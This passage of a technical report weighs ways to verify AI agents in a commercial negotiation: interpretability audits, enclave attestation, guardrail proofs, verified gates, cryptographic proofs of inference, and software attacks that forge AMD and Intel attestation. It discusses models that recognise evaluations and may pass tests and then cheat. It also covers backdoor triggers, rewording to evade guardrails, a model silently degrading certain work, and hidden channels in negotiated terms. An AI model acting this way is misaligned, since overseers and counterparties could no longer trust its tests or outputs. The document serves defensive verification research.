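A model can also mislead its testers even if no one planted a backdoor. Real prompts differ from test prompts in many small ways, and a capable model may detect these differences.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release for signs that it thought it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They trained one copy of the model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the situation as an evaluation, although it hadn't written this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked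 these cases with other methods.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Google DeepMind, starts his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an earlier case he considers influential, Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model that can tell when it is being tested negotiated for the mill, 3,000 clean practice rounds might show mainly that it recognises practice rounds.

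The leading interpretability groups have moved away from trying to explain models completely, so examining a model's weights may not free an auditor from relying on its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team made this change during 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026, towards safety work that can prove useful within 18 months.

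One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors of its models' internal activity, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

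These tools are also much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." The bakery needs evidence that B has no hidden fault, which is the kind interpretability is worst at providing. The critics are therefore right that nobody can currently certify a large model from its weights.

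### Tying an audit to the weights

A weaker aim is to make sure that an honest test applies to the agent the bakery is dealing with. Schnabl and colleagues designed attested audits for this, in which neither the auditor nor the model's owner has to show the other anything.

1. The owner sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
2. The enclave runs the test. It then publishes a quote that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
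3. Later, a second enclave loads the model for customers. It compares the model's hash with the published one and stops if they differ.
4. With each answer, the customer gets a quote linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

Keeping the questions secret also prevents the mill from training its model to pass that particular test.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a GPU and produced 1.84 words or word fragments a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 fragments, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 compares the unprotected processor with the GPU. Asad and Grunseid have since measured small losses on protected Nvidia GPUs, so both figures are out of date as a guide to cost.

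Memory limits also forced the team to compress the model. They suggest that an owner could have a compressed model audited and then offer the full one, with a quote proving that the compressed model was made from it. But this doesn't guarantee that the two models behave the same way. In the team's tests, compression lowered scores on the knowledge questions by about seven percentage points and noticeably worsened the summaries. The bakery should insist on an audit of the model that B actually runs.

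Another option is to attest a property of the model without publishing its hash. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work, which includes the systems Laminator and PAL\*M. A public program f runs in an enclave, takes the secret weights s and a public test x, and computes a result r = f(x, s). The quote contains f's measurement and a hash of x and r. The mill could use this method to prove that its model offered a price within 2% of the price given by a published formula in 99% of 5,000 test negotiations.

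This lets the mill update its model without changing the agreement, because the bakery can ask for the property without naming a model, and the mill can rerun the test on the new one. The enclave that serves the bakery must still confirm internally that it has loaded the model that passed. The property is also only a test result, so a model that has a backdoor or recognises tests could pass and then cheat.

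### Attesting a guardrail

Jin and colleagues instead attest a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's inputs, actions or answers and blocks those that break a rule. Many companies claim to use one, but customers can't tell whether they do. In their scheme, proof-of-guardrail, an open-source wrapper containing the guardrail starts first, and the enclave measures it. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. All messages between the agent and its model pass through the wrapper, and the enclave can sign a quote containing a hash of the answer.

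The team, mostly from the company Sahara AI, built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The guardrails and the agent's answers took 25 to 38% longer than without an enclave. Producing a quote added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but that is still only $0.192 an hour instead of about one cent. In simulated attacks, the checks caught every altered guardrail, quote and answer.

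The system's weaknesses matter more than its costs, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge most of them. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. Their content filter, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of unsafe material in their tests. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise evading it. If each rewording of a forbidden answer had an independent 46% chance of getting through, at least one of five would get through about 95% of the time. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent can bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

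Their prototype has two further gaps. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard both run on outside servers, so the quote shows that the wrapper contacted those services but not which weights they used. The chat version also leaves the user's question out of the quote, so a user can confirm that an answer passed through the guardrail but not that the agent gave it in reply to that question.

Using another neural network as the filter also recreates the original problem, because nobody can certify its weights either. The approach is more promising when the guardrail is simple enough to prove correct.

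### Putting the promise in the scaffold

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that defences inside a model won't be enough once agents control money and infrastructure, so AI security also needs defences in the system around the model. For the two firms, this means building the promise into the scaffold rather than the weights.

Suppose the mill promises never to charge the bakery more than 5% above a published flour price, and never to sell more than the 400 tonnes it has in stock. The mill lets an opaque model do the negotiating but gives it no power to sign. A small program in an enclave, the gate, holds the only key whose signature the bakery accepts. The model sends the gate proposed sales of q tonnes at a price of p per tonne. With I as the published price and Q as the number of tonnes already sold, the gate signs only if

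q > 0, p ≤ 1.05 × I and Q + q ≤ 400,

and then adds q to Q.

Q never exceeds 400, because it starts at 0, only a signature changes it, and the gate never signs a sale that would take it over the limit. This proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model has a backdoor that nobody can detect. Suppose the published price is $440, which makes the maximum $462, and the gate has already signed sales of 340 tonnes. If a trigger makes the model propose 80 tonnes at $600, the gate refuses. The gate only limits the damage, though, because the model can still propose 60 tonnes at $462 when it would otherwise have charged $450, which costs the bakery $720 more.

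The bakery needs a quote only for the gate and doesn't need access to the mill's weights. The mill can run its model on any server and replace it at any time. However, the gate counts only the sales it signs, so the mill could sell the same flour through another channel. The count also has to survive restarts, which depends on whether an agent stays as it was when measured. The gate can confirm which website supplied the published price, but not that the price is right.

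AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove things about such programs. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, for example that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing project for open-source software (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

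These proofs concern compiled code, the form that a processor runs. An attestation measurement is a hash of compiled code, so the proof and the quote can refer to the same bytes, and nobody has to trust the compiler that translated the source. Anthropic's proofs were for RISC-V processors, while Intel's and AMD's enclaves run x86 code, which is harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Verifying a gate of a few hundred lines now looks realistic.

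Stating the right property is the harder task. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and specification, and that writing these is now the bottleneck. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

The gate's author could easily forget the condition q > 0. The proof that Q never exceeds 400 would still go through, but the model could propose a sale of −300 tonnes, which lowers the count, and then sell 300 tonnes that the mill doesn't have. The bakery therefore has to read the specification as well as check the proof. This is feasible for three conditions, but much harder for a promise to "negotiate in good faith".

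Secrets are also harder to protect than signatures. If the bakery reveals its price limit to B's model, the model must run in an enclave too, and the model can still use any choice the gate leaves open to pass the limit to the mill. Suppose the gate allows any price from $440.00 to $462.00, to the cent, and any of 30 delivery dates. These about 66,000 combinations can carry 16 bits of information, and a whole-dollar limit below $1,000 takes only 10. Allowing only whole-dollar prices and two delivery dates leaves 46 combinations, which could still narrow a thousand possible limits down to about 22. It is safer for the bakery to send the limit only to the gate, which compares it with the mill's lowest price and computes the deal by a fixed formula, while the model negotiates the delivery terms.

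## The view that cryptographic proof should replace hardware

The bakery still needs a quote to rely on the gate's signature, so it depends on a chip maker and on whoever guards the mill's server. Some cryptographers want to remove both dependencies with a proof of inference, a cryptographic proof that a stated model produced a stated output. The mill can create the proof on any hardware, and the bakery can check it on its own computer without seeing the model's weights.

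According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), someone who queries a model can't reliably tell from the reply whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the text. Sometimes the developer itself makes the change. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* cites the system card for Claude Fable, which said that the model's behaviour would silently degrade if a classifier detected work on frontier language models.

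Attestation can also expose such changes, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that it relies on the chip vendor, ties customers to particular GPUs, and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) argues that a cryptographic proof relies only on cryptographic assumptions and that anyone can check it at any later time. A thief with Intel's signing keys can forge attestation quotes, but proofs don't use those keys. If the mill's processor is faulty or someone has tampered with it, it can at worst produce a proof that fails the bakery's check.

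### From weights to proof

Two systems from November 2026 show how this works for large models. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and Solberg built Sable at the company MoonMath.ai. Both follow the same four steps.

1. **Commit to the weights.** The mill encodes its weights with so much redundancy that two different sets of weights differ in at least half of the encoded numbers. It hashes the encoded numbers, then hashes the hashes together until only a short fingerprint is left. This commitment fixes every weight, and the mill can later reveal any encoded number and show that it belongs to the commitment.
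2. **Turn the network into arithmetic.** Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the designers replace the model with an integer version. Sable rounds each weight to a whole number from −127 to 127 and replaces functions such as the exponential with lookup tables.
3. **Prove.** The mill runs the model, commits to a record of the intermediate values, and proves that they satisfy all the equations.
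4. **Verify.** The bakery checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

For the arithmetic in step 2, Sable keeps only remainders after division by a prime p of about 2.1 billion. A false equation can then look true, since 5 and p + 5 have the same remainder. Solberg rules this out by proving limits on the size of every quantity.

Step 3 relies on a method called sumcheck. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum. Sumcheck lets the bakery check a long sum without adding it up. As a small example, take g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + 1. The mill claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11. (They are 1, 1, 3 and 6.)

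1. The mill sends s(x) = 7x + 2 as its formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The bakery checks that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The bakery picks a random number, say 3, and computes s(3) = 23. The mill now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 23.
3. The mill sends t(y) = 9y + 7 as its formula for g(3, y). The bakery checks that t(0) + t(1) = 7 + 16 = 23.
4. The bakery picks another random number, say 4, and checks that g(3, 4) = t(4) = 43.

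Suppose the mill claims a total of 20 instead. It could send the false formula 6x + 7, which passes the first check because 7 + 13 = 20. But two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, and this one meets the true line only at x = 5. Unless the bakery happens to pick 5, the mill has to defend another false claim in the next round. In general, a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, and a false total survives with probability at most

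nd/|F|,

where d is the highest power of any variable in g and |F| is the number of values from which the bakery draws its random numbers. A million terms take only 20 rounds, and Sable draws these numbers from about 2¹²⁴ values.

When the last value depends on the mill's secret weights, the bakery can't compute it, so the mill proves that the value is consistent with its commitment. The mill also proves that every recorded input-output pair for a lookup table appears in that table. The two sides don't need to exchange messages, because the mill derives each "random" number from a hash of everything it has sent so far. A Sable proof uses about a million such numbers.

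### What the proof rests on

Both systems depend on secure hash functions. Solberg treats the hash as perfectly random and calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, roughly the chance that a single attempt at a false proof succeeds. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that relying on hashes also gives FlashProve post-quantum security. Today's attestation quotes lack this protection.

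The greater danger is a mistake in the checking software. In the example above, suppose the programmer forgets to include the mill's first formula in the hash. The mill can then work out, before choosing that formula, that the first random number will be 5, so it can send 6x + 7 and have a false total of 20 accepted. OtterSec (2026), a security company, exploited omissions like this to "prove" impossible statements, such as the existence of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

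FlashProve's team guards against this by proving the protocol's main security properties in Lean. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the faster C++ verifier on every test proof. However, Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The proving program has had no formal checks. Errors in it could expose the mill's weights, but they are less dangerous for the bakery because a correct verifier rejects false proofs whatever program made them.

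The bakery also needs the right commitment. Anyone can recompute the commitment to a public model from its weights, and Solberg warns against accepting one from the server under test. If the mill's model is secret, the bakery learns no more from the commitment than it would from a hash in an attestation quote.

### What the proof hides

FlashProve produces zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the weights, but each Sable proof reveals a few hundred encoded numbers from every block of weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of these proofs would let a client reconstruct the whole model. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

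Neither system hides the bakery's message from the mill, because the mill has to run the model on that message. As with a transparent enclave, the bakery can rely on the answer, but the mill learns the bakery's price limit. Computing on encrypted data or using multi-party computation would avoid this, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both methods add significant overhead.

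Sable also makes it hard for the mill to keep secrets. The bakery must see the full text the model read, including any instructions the mill put first, or it can't tell what the proof is about. The mill therefore can't put its lowest acceptable price in the prompt.

### How fast the proofs are now

In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that proofs could handle networks as large as GPT-2, but required 10 to 20 times as much computation as running them. A year later, a system called zkLLM could handle models with up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights, where it took 388 seconds to produce a proof of only 183 kilobytes. The newest systems handle larger models, but their proofs are much larger.

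| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active at a time | Qwen models with about 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | About 59 seconds for one request, or 221 for a batch of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 398 for 16,384 |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
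| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core for 4,096 tokens |

The two overheads are not directly comparable because FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial-style set-up on eight GPUs, while Sable's is Solberg's own program for running the integer model. Both systems are still a large advance. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds when it works in batches.

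Much of the gain comes from specialised GPU software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve, another proof system, took 526 seconds on ordinary processors for the largest GPT-2 model it tested, with only 16 tokens of text. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a separate proof of about 7 kilobytes for each layer of the network, so many machines can work at once. Its measurements also cover only layers of about GPT-2's size.

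The systems also differ in how much of a reply they prove. Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token. Another setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. A reply that the mill has cut short also still passes, so the mill could remove a final sentence that made its offer conditional without the bakery noticing.

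Sable proves the whole reply, including where the reply ends. The random choices come from a seed that depends on a number the bakery supplies, so the mill can't pick them freely. The mill can still refuse to answer until it gets a seed it likes. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

The integer version is also a slightly different model. When both choose their most likely next token, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. The effect on ability seems smaller, at least for Sable's two Qwen3 models, which scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A provider must therefore either serve customers the integer model or find a way to prove something about the original.

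### Running the model again

The simplest alternative is for a checker to run the model again on some of the inputs. If the checker repeats a random fraction s of the replies and m of all the replies are dishonest, it catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

With s = 1%, it has a 95% chance of exposing a provider that cheats 300 times, but only a 1% chance of exposing one that cheats once. This suits a customer who buys millions of replies much better than it suits a bakery that negotiates a single large contract.

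The provider must also be unable to alter its records once it knows which ones will be checked. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, proposes recording traffic with network taps and committing to the records first. An isolated facility then reruns a random selection.

Rerunning a computation honestly can still give a different result because computers round fractions. If a machine keeps three significant digits, it computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds down after each step, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it handles together. A tiny difference in the sum can change one token when two candidates are almost equally likely, and every later token may then change too.

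MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that these differences are predictable. The researchers could reproduce the GPU's results exactly by simulating its rounding in software. A checker that knows the details of the provider's hardware and software could then treat any difference as evidence of cheating, but the provider may not want to disclose those details.

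### Fingerprints and statistical tests

Another solution is to allow small differences. In *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A checker with the weights runs the finished text through the model and tests whether the resulting activations are close enough to the fingerprint. The researchers report no missed changes and no false alarms in their tests, which included different types of GPU. They list low-precision arithmetic and some ways of sampling text among the method's limitations.

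Song's system also allows for rounding and produced no false alarms in 1.85 million checks of matrix calculations. By the same calculation as for clean practice negotiations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6 per million, at 95% confidence. If a proof includes 315 such checks, up to one honest reply in 2,000 could fail. To reach a target of about one in a million, Song relies on mathematical limits on rounding errors, which hold as long as the GPU software keeps to its stated precision.

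A customer without the weights can only compare replies statistically, for example by asking a suspect service and a known copy the same questions many times. This works poorly when a provider substitutes another model only occasionally. If a fraction q of replies come from the other model, the statistical difference shrinks in proportion to q, and the number of replies needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/q². A test that needs 100 replies to detect complete substitution would need about 10,000 at q = 10%.

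### Proving only a sample

Sampled proofs are meant to let a customer check a model's output without having the weights, while avoiding most of the computation that a full proof requires. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the provider commit to a record of the whole computation and then reveal a randomly chosen path through the network. On the 7-billion-weight model that took zkLLM 388 seconds, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12 milliseconds. But the 3.4 MB proof reveals some of the weights, and a single path is much weaker evidence than a proof of the whole computation.

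Song's design hides the weights and private instructions, and works with the provider's usual software instead of an integer model. It checks 105 random samples in each of three groups. If half the computation in a group is bad, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has less than one chance in 2⁴⁰ of succeeding. But the system is at an early stage. A full run on a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet finished proving that this version leaks no secrets.

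The default settings are also wrong for bargaining. A provider can skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass every time. These settings deter a company that wants to save money by using a cheaper model, but the mill has to change only the few tokens that state the price. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the attacks the system protects against. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, about 6.6 times as many, and would still let a changed price through.

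### Accepting the answer unless somebody objects

Optimistic schemes check nothing by default. The operator deposits money and publishes a commitment to its computation, and a challenger who gets a different result can start a dispute. The two sides compare their records at the halfway point, then repeatedly halve the disputed part until only one step is left for a referee to check. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. The computation has to be repeatable bit for bit, and at least one honest party must have the weights.

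If the chance of a challenge is q, a mill that would gain G by cheating has no reason to cheat as long as

(1 − q)G ≤ qD,

where D is the deposit. With a 1% chance of a challenge and a possible gain of $10,000, the deposit must be at least $990,000. Sun and colleagues warn that these schemes fail when a few opportunities are worth far more than the rest, and mention a $20 million loss from such an imbalance. Nobody can set the right deposit without knowing the largest possible gain.

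### The methods compared

The costs and delays below come from Asad and Grunseid and from Jin and colleagues for enclaves, and from FlashProve and Sable for proofs.

| | Enclave | Full proof of inference | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 to 3% of throughput on well-configured GPUs | About 40 to 95 times the ordinary computation | One more run for each reply checked |
| Delay | About a tenth of a second for a quote | About one to seven minutes, plus checking | At least another run, and longer if there is a dispute |
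| Can the operator read the prompt? | No, if the hardware is secure | Yes | Yes, and so can the checker |
| Can the verifier avoid seeing the weights? | Yes | Yes | No, unless it delegates the check |
| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker, its firmware and whoever guards the machine | Hash functions and the checking software | An honest checker and complete records |
| What it establishes | Which program the enclave loaded and, if that program signs its outputs, where they came from | That this output follows from these weights and this input | That the sampled outputs match, exactly or within a tolerance |

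For a public pricing rule with no secret inputs, a proof is the best option if the parties can wait a few minutes. An enclave is the only practical option in the table when each agent must hide its figures from the other agent's owner.

### One output among many copies

A proof establishes which model produced an output, but not what else the agent runs or how it chose which output to send. Every proof would still be valid if the mill let a second, unrecorded model decide what to do and used the proved model only to write polite messages. The proofs would also be valid if the mill ran the proved model on twenty versions of its private instructions and sent the reply it liked best.

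An ordinary proof can't rule out a second copy, however much cryptography improves, because the proof concerns numbers, and anyone who has the numbers can copy them. For the same reason, the mill can't prove that it has deleted the bakery's secret. With an enclave, the bakery can insist on messages signed with the enclave's own key. A copy outside the enclave can't sign those messages, provided the hardware keeps the key secret.

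A proof also doesn't connect what the agent wrote to what the mill did. B may promise 60 tonnes in a fully proved message while an employee sends the flour to another customer. The two firms can close part of this gap by putting deposits in a blockchain contract that acts only on proved outputs.

That arrangement is enough for program equilibrium without trusted hardware. Each owner commits to a program. Both then reveal their code, and the contract accepts a move only if it comes with a proof that the committed program produced it after reading the other program's code. The mill can keep other programs, but the contract won't accept their outputs. The method works only when the contract controls everything at stake, so it can settle a deposit but can't ensure that flour is delivered.

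The mill's gate from the previous section also needs something besides a proof. A proof can show that a proposed sale keeps the total within 400 tonnes, given Q, the tonnes already sold. But the mill could use the same old value of Q for two sales and produce a valid proof for each, even if together they exceed the limit. Either an enclave has to protect the current value of Q, or the firms have to record it somewhere the mill can't alter.

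### Using both

Running the prover inside an enclave would combine the strengths of both methods. While the hardware is secure, the mill can't read the bakery's price limit. If somebody breaks the hardware, the limit leaks, but the mill still can't pass off another model's answer as the agreed model's. The proof has to be zero-knowledge, or the mill might learn the limit from it.

A combination that takes less computation uses a quote for every reply and a proof for a random few. With FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times, proving 1% of replies would add 72 to 94% to the computation needed to run the model. Proving one in a thousand would add less than 10%. The proofs would eventually expose a provider that forged quotes regularly, but probably not one that forged a single quote for a valuable deal. The provider has to commit to each computation before it learns which replies it must prove.

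MIRI gives proofs a smaller role. Its plan relies on simple, secure devices to record and compare data. MIRI's first choice for checking is reruns in isolated facilities, and its second is zero-knowledge proofs, if they mature enough.

### What would settle the choice for frontier models

Cost alone is unlikely to rule out cryptographic proof for valuable negotiations. Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which is trivial beside a $180,000 contract for 400 tonnes of flour. But for a company serving millions of ordinary conversations, a 40-fold overhead is prohibitive.

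Long texts are a harder problem because the computation for attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one text of the same total length, 16,384 tokens, so attention accounts for about half the time on the long text. If the same pattern continued, a negotiation history of 131,072 tokens would take nearly four hours on one GPU. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies similar proofs to training, finds that softmax, a single operation within attention, already takes 56 to 64% of proving time for models with just over a billion weights.

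Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* judged that proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. In a convincing test, a frontier developer would prove within a few minutes that the model it serves produced complete replies, using random sampling and a context of more than 100,000 tokens. Outside experts would also have to attack the checking software for some time without getting it to accept a false proof.

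If that succeeded, public commitments about which model produced a reply would no longer need trusted hardware. Private bargaining would still need it, unless computing on encrypted data became fast enough for large models. Until then, whether the bakery should trust an enclave with its price limit depends on how hard it is to break the enclave or forge its attestation quote.

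## Forging a quote through software and firmware

Suppose the mill runs B on a server in its own office. The mill can replace the hypervisor and the boot firmware without opening the case. Intel and AMD designed their enclaves assuming an operator might do this, so an enclave fails at its main purpose if software alone can forge a quote.

The mill could steal the attestation key and sign any statement it likes, or it could get genuine hardware to sign a wrong measurement. A stolen key is more useful because it works on any computer and for any program until the manufacturer revokes it. The second attack works only on the machine the mill has tampered with, but it leaves no stolen key for the manufacturer to discover.

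The bakery's other checks don't help in either case, because a dishonest version of B can generate its own key pair and put the bakery's fresh challenge into the quote, just as the honest version would.

### How SGX lost its keys

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues stole attestation keys from Intel's SGX in 2018 with an attack called Foreshadow. Processors save time by using data before they have finished checking whether a program may access it. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but its caches have already changed, and a program can detect the change by timing its own memory accesses. Foreshadow used this to read enclave memory, including the attestation key in Intel's quoting enclave, even though that enclave's code had no bug. SGX used group signatures at the time, so a verifier couldn't tell which machine's key had been stolen.

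Intel closed the leak by updating its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and issued new attestation keys to updated machines. In 2020, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues extracted keys again through a different leak. Their attack, SGAxe, worked on an up-to-date machine that Intel's attestation service accepted. Intel patched this leak too.

A patch protects a verifier only once operators install it and the verifier requires it. In their 2022 study SGX.Fail, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined deployed products, including Secret Network, which keeps transactions private by giving every node's enclave the same master secret. The researchers joined the network with a vulnerable machine and extracted the secret, which could have decrypted private transactions back to the network's launch. Intel had already published the flaw they used, but a fix has to pass from Intel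 to the motherboard maker and then to each machine's owner. Intel allowed months for this before its attestation service marked unpatched machines as out of date.

### The table that protects AMD's enclaves

Most recent software forgeries involve AMD's SEV-SNP. They trick the hardware without stealing a key, by exploiting the way the processor keeps track of memory.

SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory, but encryption alone doesn't stop a hypervisor from overwriting a page or restoring an old copy. AMD therefore added the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory and what they may do with it. The hardware checks the table before it allows an access. A server with a terabyte of memory has about 268 million pages, so the table is too large to keep on the chip and sits in main memory.

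Once the table is complete, it also protects the pages that hold it. It can't do this while it is empty, so AMD has the Platform Security Processor (PSP) fill it in. The PSP is a small separate processor on the same chip that runs firmware signed by AMD and starts before the main cores.

The PSP also measures each virtual machine once, at launch. It stores the measurement in a page of main memory and copies it into every quote the machine later requests. The PSP encrypts this page with a key that it generates at each restart. But *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) points out that only the table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting the encrypted contents, because the page has no integrity check of its own.

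An operator who corrupts the table can therefore change what the PSP signs without learning a key. The mill launches the honest B and saves the encrypted measurement. It then launches a dishonest B and replaces the new encrypted measurement with the saved one. The PSP decrypts the saved copy and signs the honest measurement.

The same page holds a setting that allows debugging, which lets the hypervisor have the PSP read or change the virtual machine's memory. A quote shows whether debugging is on. If the mill turns it on after the bakery has checked the quote, the mill can read the bakery's price limit and B's private key, even though the quote was true when it was made.

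### Five ways around the table

*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes an attack that exploits a gap between two protections. While the PSP fills in the table, a barrier stops the main cores from writing to that part of memory. But the barrier acts only at the memory itself, so a core can prepare a write in its cache and hold it there. When the table is ready, the barrier is removed and the table's own checks take over. Those checks happen before a write enters the cache, so the waiting write goes through unchecked. A single 8-byte write is enough, because it can change the entry that protects the table.

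Fabricked attacks the network inside the chip, which sends each read or write either to main memory or to a device. AMD lets the boot firmware set some of the routing rules, even though it doesn't trust that firmware. The firmware should then ask the PSP to lock the rules, but the PSP never checked that it had done so. Schlüter and colleagues also found that the network applied the rules for devices to the PSP's memory writes, even where those rules covered main memory addresses. They could therefore make the PSP's writes disappear, leaving the table as the hypervisor had set it while the PSP reported a successful start.

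They suggest that the PSP check the lock, or set it itself, then rebuild its own map of memory. They couldn't tell whether fixing the routing would require new chips.

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's *BREAKFAST* shows how a hypervisor can exploit the PSP's privileges. The hypervisor can move the addresses of certain internal components so that they overlap with main memory. When it then requests a routine memory operation, the PSP writes to one of those components instead, with the highest privilege on the chip. The researchers used this to switch off the unit that enforces the table's restrictions on devices such as graphics cards. A graphics card could then overwrite the stored measurement in about a millisecond.

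Another attack by Schlüter and Shinde, described in XCA's *Staleus* (2026), makes the PSP ignore the main cores' caches. Normally, the PSP and the main cores read the same contents even when the latest version is still in a core's cache. Under the attack, the hypervisor can keep its own version of the page that holds the measurement and later write it over the PSP's version.

Mior, which became public in November 2026, redirects the PSP's writes as Fabricked did, but to a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers believe the PSP reads its values back to check them, which is why they needed a card that can return what the PSP wrote. XCA's *Mior* (2026) confirms that the start-up checks pass while critical protections remain uninitialised. In one test, the researchers switched on debugging in a protected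 virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's quotes described the harmless software.

| Attack | What the operator must control | AMD chips tested | Result | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Worked every time | Firmware update |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | One Zen 5 model | Forged measurement worked every time | Firmware fix |
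| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor (and a graphics card in the tests) | One Zen 4 and one Zen 5 model | Worked in 100,000 trials each of debugging and forgery | Security advisory in May 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | One Zen 4 and one Zen 5 model | Worked every time | Security advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a plug-in device | One Zen 5 model | All 1,000 debugging attempts worked | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

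(Zen 3, 4 and 5 are successive generations of AMD's processor design, and all three support SEV-SNP.)

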